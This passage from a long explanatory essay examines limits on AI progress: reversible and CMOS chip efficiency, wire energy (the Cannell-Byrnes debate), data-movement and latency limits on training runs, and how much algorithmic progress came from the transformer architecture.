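A rise that takes 20 times RC loses a tenth as much as an abrupt switch, and one that takes 200 times RC loses a hundredth. The formula sets no lower limit, so the designer can keep reducing the loss by slowing the circuit down, much as Bérut and colleagues did with the bead.

Saving energy this way makes each circuit slower, and if each one runs a hundred times slower, a chipmaker needs a hundred times as many to get the same output. Slowing down also stops saving energy at some point, because transistors constantly leak a little current, and a slower operation gives them more time to leak. Frank and Edwards modelled this trade-off with the industry's own forecasts for transistors. Their preliminary results show a gain of up to nearly 400 times over conventional CMOS, or about 2.6 OOMs, with the largest gains in chips that run at very low power.

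The circuits are larger as well. In the design that Łukowski and colleagues simulated, every gate computes both its result and the opposite. An inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, takes six transistors instead of the usual two. One of the two outputs charges on every cycle even if the data have not changed, whereas an ordinary gate uses switching energy only when its output changes. Signals must also arrive in step with a four-phase power supply. In a small circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates only delay signals so that they arrive on time.

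Some losses in this design do not shrink when the circuit slows down. For instance, the transistor that returns charge to the supply shuts off when the voltage gets low, which wastes the charge still on the wire. In the simulations, the energy saving over ordinary CMOS reached about five times at reduced speeds. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), the same group found a similar saving, up to 5.3 times, for an adder.

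Physical chips have achieved less so far. Michael Frank, who worked on the 400-fold estimate, was a student interested in AI in the 1990s, and turned to the physical limits of computing when he realised how much energy AI would use, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). He now works at Vaire Computing, a company founded in London that makes reversible chips. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the company tested a chip, Ice River, that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy, and that neither saves much without the other.

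A saving of 30% is about 0.15 orders of magnitude. The chip was a first attempt, and Vaire's engineers had spent most of their effort on the power supply. The logic was only "shift registers and adders", which co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe were simple and unoptimised. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, published in April 2026, the analyst Jon Peddie still classed the company's silicon as proof of concept. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and cites theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times the efficiency of ordinary chips. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University who was not involved, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream, partly because it is slow and adding circuits to compensate raises the cost.

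Reversible computing is a known way to avoid Landauer's bound, and its parts work, so the bound cannot be the final limit on AI hardware. But a forecast that relies on going past the bound assumes that engineers will improve on Ice River by many orders of magnitude, and there is no trend yet from which to estimate how long that would take.

### Limits that remain without erasure

Reversible computers still obey a limit on speed. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. The time depends on the system's average energy E above the lowest energy it can have. If each operation requires such a change, then:

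operations per second ≤ 4E/h

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so one joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations a second. E is the energy the computer contains. In principle, it could keep computing with the same joule forever, so this limit doesn't depend on whether the computer erases anything.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer. If all of its mass were available as energy, it could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though it would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. However, Stephen Jordan showed in 2017 that some quantum systems could in theory compute faster than the formula permits for their energy. He argued that a firm limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals can travel.

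The exact figure makes no difference to present forecasts of AI. A computer that ran at Forethought's limit on one watt would do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If it contained one joule of energy, under the Margolus-Levitin formula it could still run 200 trillion times faster. Forecasts that involve vast numbers of new chips come no closer to the limit, because each chip also adds energy, which raises the permitted number of operations.

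## How much room do silicon chips and their wiring have left?

Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one, and today's chips probably use most of their energy moving bits. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires accounted for about half of the energy a processor used when its signals changed, and they think the share has grown since. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire still takes about as much charge per volt as it did in 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

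They add up the two uses of energy to estimate how efficient CMOS chips could become. They count a processor as CMOS only if it is digital, represents data as electric charge, turns the energy of each switch into heat, keeps memory separate from arithmetic and contains no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. A designer could drop any of these conditions, so the result is a paradigm ceiling.

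### The energy in one operation

The model has three lines:

energy per operation = switching energy + wire energy

switching energy = energy per switch × switches per operation

wire energy = capacitance per metre × average length × number of wires × V²

Capacitance is the charge a wire holds per volt. The formula has CV² rather than ½CV² because it includes the energy used in both charging and draining the wire.

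| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The paper's estimate of the energy per switch starts from Landauer's bound and adds energy for reliability. The paper gives the bound as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, but that is kT; the bound is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error makes little difference, because the range in the table comes from earlier studies and spans a factor of more than 30. The paper derives the number of wires from the number of switches by assuming that each switch charges at least one wire.

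Wire capacitance has barely changed, and industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 all put it at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, the least favourable value in the table. Thinner wires have less capacitance, but their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls, so signals slow down. Better insulation between the wires could cut capacitance by a factor of about four at most, but Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold improvement.

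To estimate wire length, they start from NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about one every 100 nanometres. They infer from the chip's power consumption that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates in that generation. They assume this ratio will hold as the gate spacing shrinks to somewhere between 38 nanometres, the industry's forecast for 2037, and 2.5 nanometres.

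Lowering the voltage offers the largest energy savings, because halving it cuts the wire energy to a quarter. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and in theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. But even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, the current changes only tenfold for every 0.06 volts, so at 0.036 volts a transistor that is on would pass only about four times as much current as one that is off. The circuits needed to correct the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

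If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges repeatedly and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Their estimate is lower because in most draws the energy for either switching or wires is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

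These estimates leave out the current that transistors constantly leak, and the history of leakage gives reason for caution about such estimates. In the early 2000s, the industry expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. At the leakage rates of older transistors, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would lose about 520 watts. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin of silicon, which cut that loss to about a hundredth of a watt.

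The estimate is generous in one respect, because it takes its average wire length from the arithmetic circuits and hardly counts the much longer distances data travels to memory.

### How far present chips are from the ceiling

The H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ per joule is for 4-bit operations. By the square rule for multipliers, a 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the H100's figure. Without this adjustment the ratio would be more than 3,000, because it would compare 4-bit operations with 16-bit ones.

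Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. It covers roughly one standard deviation on either side of the central estimate, so even if their model is right, there is about a one in three chance that the true ceiling lies outside the range.

The answer also depends on the precision of the numbers. For 8-bit numbers, the same rule puts the ceiling at about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The H100 does 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 2.9 × 10¹² per joule. (The figure of 3.96 × 10¹⁵ that Frank and Edwards use includes multiplications by zero, which the chip can skip.) That leaves room for about a 400-fold improvement. Halving the number of bits only doubles the H100's speed, although it should cut the multiplier's energy use to a quarter.

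Newer chips have used up some of this room. Forethought's round figure for March 2025, 10¹³ operations per joule at 8 bits, leaves room for about a 120-fold improvement. According to Ho and colleagues, the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years before their paper. If it has kept that pace since the H100's launch in 2022, chips at the end of 2026 are about three times as efficient as the H100 and can improve roughly 70-fold more at 16 bits. At the same pace, those six or so doublings would last until the early 2040s. The low end of the 50-to-1,000 range moves that date to the late 2030s, and the high end moves it to the late 2040s.

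Chips cost much more than the electricity that runs them, so energy efficiency has a limited effect on the price of computing. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. Electricity would become the main cost only if chips got much cheaper. Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips at their maximum energy efficiency, running on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could do about 10³⁵ operations in a year, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

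### Sending one bit one millimetre

To see how far wires are from Landauer's bound, take a wire one millimetre long with the usual capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, at 0.6 volts:

C = 0.2 picofarads = 2 × 10⁻¹³ F

CV² = 2 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.6² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J

Charging a millimetre of wire to send a signal takes about 70 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), roughly 25 million times the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. This energy depends on three choices: to signal by charging a strip of metal, to use a voltage that transistors can respond to, and to put the sender and receiver a millimetre apart. Calculating it doesn't require temperature or Boltzmann's constant.

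The distances inside a real computer are often longer. Ho and colleagues collected typical costs for the hardware of 2023 and earlier:

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 femtojoules |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules |
| Sending a bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 femtojoules |
| Reading a bit from main memory | about 5,000 femtojoules |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about as much energy as 500 arithmetic operations on numbers of that size. Unless the chip uses each number hundreds of times after reading it, more efficient arithmetic hardly reduces total energy use.

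Sending data as light avoids having to charge the whole length of a wire. An optical link uses most of its energy in the devices at its two ends, so it has an advantage mainly over long distances, such as between chips or racks. It is little help inside a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons there. This makes optical parts too bulky to replace wires that are often less than a thousandth of a millimetre long.

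Stacking layers of circuits shortens the wires. Shortening the example wire to a tenth of a millimetre would reduce the energy it uses to about 7 femtojoules. But a stack must shed its heat through the same outer surface as a single layer, so doubling the layers without lowering the power of each one doubles the heat per square millimetre.

Putting memory next to the arithmetic, or doing the arithmetic inside the memory, could save much more energy. A large GPU's memory chips are about three centimetres away from it, and the wire formula gives about 2,000 femtojoules to move each bit that far at 0.6 volts. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates that a GPU system running an artificial network as large as the brain would use about 3,000 joules to fetch all of the network's connection strengths once, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In the brain, a synapse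 both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel any distance, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connections. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold figure leaves out the saving from arithmetic inside the memory because their definition of CMOS excludes such designs.

### Is the cost of a wire a law of nature?

Cannell, who has a background in neuroscience and GPU programming, nevertheless argued that wires were already close to the minimum energy that physics allows. His model divides a wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with an energy of one electronvolt. Each tile copies the bit from its neighbour and later erases it, so each must use at least the energy set by Landauer's bound, plus a margin for reliability. At one electronvolt per tile, about 56 times Landauer's bound, sending a bit one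 millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules. With elaborate error correction, each tile can use a tenth of that energy, and the total falls to 10 femtojoules. Real wires fall within this range, and so does the example above.

From this and similar calculations, Cannell concluded that GPUs were within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit for conventional computers, and the brain within about one. He then applied the result to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the brain were a million times less efficient than conventional hardware could be, a machine that had just matched it could still improve a millionfold, perhaps very fast. If the brain is near the limit, a machine that matches it has much less room to improve. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a self-improving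 AI to wipe out humanity. Cannell wrote that if the brain's hardware and its learning methods are both efficient, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement".

Steven Byrnes (2023), a physicist by training, replied in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. All the data on Earth, for example, travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. Byrnes also rejects modeling a wire as a series of tiles. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the signal reaches the other end long before the rise is complete, so the whole wire changes together. No part of the wire copies a bit from another part, so no bits need to be erased along the way.

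On this view, the energy use comes from a mismatch between the voltages that wires and transistors need. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because heat pushes electrons over any lower barrier. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal readable above its electrical noise. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because that is much simpler. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so the wire uses about 500,000 times as much as it needs, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude. In the one-millimetre example, a 0.7-millivolt signal would use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only 34 times Landauer's bound.

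To get that saving, a chip would need either a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor or a switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates but is not particularly optimistic about them. One is a pair of piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage and produce a voltage when squeezed. Another is a tiny mechanical relay, in which a moving arm connects or disconnects two conductors. Some have worked in laboratories, but a group at IBM seems to have given up on the piezoelectric version, and nobody has made any of them by the billion at a reasonable price.

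Both models give about the right answer for present chips, so those chips cannot show which model is correct. The models disagree about wires that are thicker or run at lower voltages. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a contest to check Cannell's analysis, which he found impressive but could not judge. One entrant calculated that 100 metres of coaxial cable would turn about 0.9 watts into heat while carrying up to 160 billion bits a second (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*). That comes to about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure. The calculation assumes ideal coding and a receiver that can read very weak signals. The cable is also far too thick for a chip, but a law about all metal wires has to cover thick ones.

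Cannell conceded part of this in a comment under Byrnes's essay, where he called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He wrote that he had meant a trade-off among conventional devices, and that larger wires can carry bits with much less energy. Carbon nanotubes might do so with about a thousandth of the energy per nanometre, though more slowly. He still held that small, fast wires face a hard limit, citing as evidence that evolution and engineers had arrived at similar energy use with entirely different materials. Byrnes considers the match between Cannell's formula and real wires a coincidence. Another commenter traced the tile model to papers about the densest possible circuits, where the output of each switch has to feed about four others. The commenter noted that the same researchers use the ordinary capacitance formula for long wires.

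The prize money went to four critics, including Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS paper. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, had been sympathetic to Cannell but came to think the tile model "seems likely invalid". The coaxial cable and the wire equations support this view. But the two sides have similar estimates of what conventional chips can achieve. The 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues amounts to 2.3 orders of magnitude, slightly more than Cannell's one or two.

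The inference from the chip estimate to a slow takeoff is weaker than the estimate itself. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Byrnes noted that an AI as capable as a person could use 1,000 times the power of a brain and still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, except about robots, which have to carry their own power supply, and said the GPU shortage was by far the tighter constraint. An AI can also use more hardware. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* said that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

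Cannell still held that his analysis undermines the case for a fast takeoff. He argued that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and its learning methods over the same period, so if the hardware is efficient, the methods probably are too. He may be right, but measurements of wires can't test whether the brain's learning methods are efficient.

### How large can one training run get?

A company can build more chips even if each one stops improving, but it also has to make them work together on the same model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run the chips and methods of the time would allow. They found that a cluster of H100s can do a run below about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at close to full efficiency, but that no number of H100s can finish a run above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months.

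In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and update them all. The next step cannot start until this one is finished, and within a step each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. Extra chips therefore help only by sharing the work within a step.

The smaller each chip's share of the work, the more data it has to move for the arithmetic it does. The work is like a cube whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface is the data that chips must fetch or exchange. Cutting it into smaller cubes adds surface but leaves the total volume the same. An H100 multiplies so much faster than it reads its memory that it has to use each byte about 300 times to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the links between chips are even slower than its memory.

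Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the first limit at the point where each chip's output falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. H100s reach it at training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models, or 7 × 10²⁸ for models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The older A100 gets slightly further with ordinary models, to 3 × 10²⁸, because NVIDIA roughly tripled the arithmetic speed for the H100 but only doubled the speed of the connections between chips. Past the limit, a company can still train larger models, but it gets less and less work from each chip.

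Power would become a problem at about the same point. Doing 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 2.5 million H100s running at full speed. They would draw 1.8 gigawatts, about twice as much as the largest data centres now use.

The second limit comes from latency, the delay before a chip can start or pass on a piece of work, however small. It follows from a short calculation:

1. A network with 100 layers, each with two multiplications of large tables, needs 400 of these multiplications in a row per step, because the calculation runs forwards through the layers and then backwards at twice as many points as there are layers each way.
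2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens (pieces of text) per batch, that makes nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

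In general:

largest run ∝ (batch size × run length ÷ (layers × latency))²

The limit rises with the square of the run's length and falls with the square of latency. A run of six months instead of three could therefore be four times as large, and a tenfold cut in latency would raise the limit a hundredfold. About half of the 9 microseconds is the time an A100 needs to do even a tiny multiplication with standard software, and the rest allows for the network. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so present latency is well above what distance alone would impose on a cluster in one building. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think 0.9 microseconds is about the least that anything like current technology could reach.

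Faster links alone would raise the first limit only to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even if every H100 could reach every other at the speed now limited to groups of eight. A tenfold cut in latency alone would raise it to 10²⁹, and both changes together would raise it to 5 × 10³¹.

Batch size matters even more. A larger batch gives the chips more to do in each step, but beyond a critical size the extra text barely improves the update. That critical size grows as models improve, and nobody knows exactly how fast. The baseline assumes that it grows with the sixth root of the training computation, about as fast as the number of layers. The company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would raise the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and the second could reach 3 × 10³⁶. A run of that size would need about 20 times the world's yearly energy supply, even on chips at the CMOS ceiling.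 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the faster growth rather optimistic.

Cost and electricity supply may limit the size of training runs before latency does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about a trillion dollars. A run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would take about three billion H100s at full speed, drawing about 2,000 gigawatts. Chips at the CMOS efficiency limit would need only about 10 gigawatts for the same run, so latency would matter more in practice as chips became more efficient.

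These limits also apply only to a single training run, not to how many models a company trains side by side or how many copies of a finished model it runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better links to bring a gain of at most two orders of magnitude, and think any further gain would have to come from learning methods that work with much larger batches or from networks with fewer, wider layers. They found little good research on how much performance a network loses when its designers trade depth for width.

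## How much of past algorithmic progress came from changing the architecture?

Effective compute has two factors, physical computation and software. The limits on chips and training runs apply to physical computation, but by most estimates software is improving faster than chips. Whether the transformer's ceiling would also limit software progress depends on how much of the past gain came from refining one design rather than replacing it.

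To measure software progress, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs

Both methods must reach the same result, usually the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is irreducible, since nobody could predict every word of a text from the words before it.

### How fast has software improved?

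The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily with time:

loss = A/(N × gᵗ)ᵅ + B/(D × hᵗ)ᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the number of years since the start. The factors g and h are the yearly gains from using parameters and text more efficiently. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so software multiplies effective compute by g × h each year. The fitted value of g × h is about 2.8, usually rounded to 3, so the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. The statistical range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

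Between 2014 and 2023 this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold, while the physical computation used in training grew about a millionfold. But the 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years, and no comparison between models in the data shows a gain of 10,000-fold or more.

Later estimates are mostly higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computation any model needed to reach a given test score between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 60-fold. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. His estimate covers all of training, including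 the later stages that teach a model to reason, which the 2024 paper left out.

Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and a few odd pairs of models can produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. Some small models also learn from the output of larger ones, and the usual accounting leaves out the computation that went into the larger models. The 2024 paper also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have inflated its estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

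### Taking a transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it does | Gain on its own |
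|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | shapes the output of each artificial neuron | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule | shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05 |

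Multiplying such figures together, as researchers often do, overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the network needed 1.33 times as much computation, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. For the whole step from an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, to a modern transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in a Model T, because the rest of the car was not built for it, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

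Some innovations were too hard to test at this size. Published estimates put the gain from better training text at up to threefold, from better ways of cutting text into pieces at about 1.6-fold, and from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, at about twofold. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger than that.

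### An advantage that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to model size. An LSTM processes text in order and stores information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access any earlier part of the text directly. They trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to come within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5, which takes larger models.

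They also trained a transformer with components like those of 2017. It was slightly worse than the modern one at every size, but its loss fell almost as steeply. The fitted formulas, with C for training computation and 1.9 for the irreducible loss, are:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with about the cube root of its computation, C, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, whereas the modern components save about the same fraction of the computation at any size.

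A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide computation between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation for a larger model and relatively little for more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice did little harm to the models of 2020, but it wasted more computation as models were trained at larger scales.

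At the computation typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues divide the gain since the LSTM like this:

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else they counted) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, each one's share depends on its logarithm. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the change of architecture alone for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's 22,000. The gap could reflect better data, many innovations that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

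Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of only 7.2 times (range 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of total progress on a logarithmic scale. In their formula, the transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grew as companies trained larger models, the formula would attribute that growth to the passage of time instead of to the transformer. They warned that the benefits of innovations might depend on scale, and they tried versions of the formula in which the slopes changed over time. Those versions predicted the data almost as well, so the historical data alone could not determine which version was right.

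The experiments that point to the larger share were very small. The biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older GPUs. Epoch AI, reviewing an earlier version of the paper, noted that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to hold even further, because the fitted formulas imply that an LSTM would need about 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²². The mistake that Chinchilla corrected came partly from fitting curves to models that were too small, and Gundlach and colleagues used even smaller ones.

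Over such a distance, small errors in the slopes greatly change the total gain. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The LSTM might also scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Still, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation tested, and a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than any of the multipliers.

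### Progress compared with what?

Suppose that after 2017 nobody had improved the transformer at all, and companies had simply trained the same design with more computation each year. The fitted formulas give these gains:

| Training computation | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the 2017-style transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 14 | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 130 | 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | about 1,300 | 1 |

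In this example, nobody has invented anything since 2017. Comparing each year's models with an LSTM would still show rapid algorithmic progress, while comparing them with the first transformer would show none, and both measurements would be correct.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for modern transformers with mixture-of-experts. As training runs grow, the gain over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over a transformer without mixture-of-experts stays at a factor of 2. A forecaster who applies the 63% rate to today's transformers therefore predicts gains that there is no reason to expect.

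The estimate of zero depends on mixture-of-experts giving the same advantage at every scale, which now looks doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two other studies in which the advantage grows with computation. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, progress has continued even when measured against an ordinary transformer, though much of it would still have come from using a known idea at a larger scale.

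The choice of reference also affects what we can predict from a yearly rate. A rate measured against the LSTM while computation was growing quickly doesn't show how fast software would improve if computation stopped growing. This matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

### A forecast from 2016

In 2016 the LSTM was the leading design for language models, and a careful forecaster might well have taken its scaling as the limit for the whole field. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) seemed to support this view. It tested LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network on growing portions of a large text collection. The loss fell smoothly, with an exponent of about −0.066, so doubling the text reduced it by only about 4.5%. Because the two designs differed considerably but had almost exactly the same exponent, the forecaster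 could naturally have concluded that the slope came from language itself and that no new design would change it.

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used these curves to estimate what it would take to reach targets that experts had set for several tasks. Speech recognition would need 33 times as much data, and models that predict text letter by letter would need 971 times as much. Training would take "decades to centuries" on the computers of the time. They advised chip designers to provide much more memory for recurrent networks. They also said that changes in model design were very hard to predict, so their projection covered only known designs. Reading it as a forecast for AI would require assuming that no better design was coming.

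The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues later fitted give a rough estimate of the forecaster's error. For a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM curve predicts a loss about 1.3 above the irreducible level, while the curve for the 2017-style transformer predicts about 0.8. An LSTM would need roughly 1,300 times as much computation to reach 0.8. That would take about five more years if training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate the paper uses for notable models. So even with an accurate forecast for LSTMs, the forecaster might have predicted this level of language-model performance five years too late, and the delay would have kept growing.

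Small experiments would have given little sign of how large the transformer's advantage would become. Extrapolated to smaller scales, the two curves cross somewhere between 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM is better. Even at the scale of the component tests, the transformer's advantage was less than tenfold. A future design with a steeper slope could look just as unremarkable, or even worse than a well-tuned transformer, until someone trains a large enough version.

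The forecaster would also have been wrong about recurrent networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same computation across almost five orders of magnitude, up to nearly 10²³ FLOP. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation in a transformer's attention layers but only doubles it in the xLSTM's recurrent layers, which leaves more computation for a larger network.

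Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. They compared it with a 2023 transformer design without mixture-of-experts, so the result doesn't show that the xLSTM would beat the best current models. It does show that the ceiling came from the design of the 2016 LSTM and not from recurrence itself. The xLSTM also uses ideas from transformers, since it can process a whole training text in parallel and alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of simple layer that transformers use.

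### Do researchers soon get close to a method's ceiling?

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's account of wires, draws on these findings in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to contrast two views of machine-learning research. On one view, people trying to do a particular thing soon get close to the best their data and hardware allow, and large gains come from doing something else. On the other, every method has a huge stock of possible improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together add up to several orders of magnitude.

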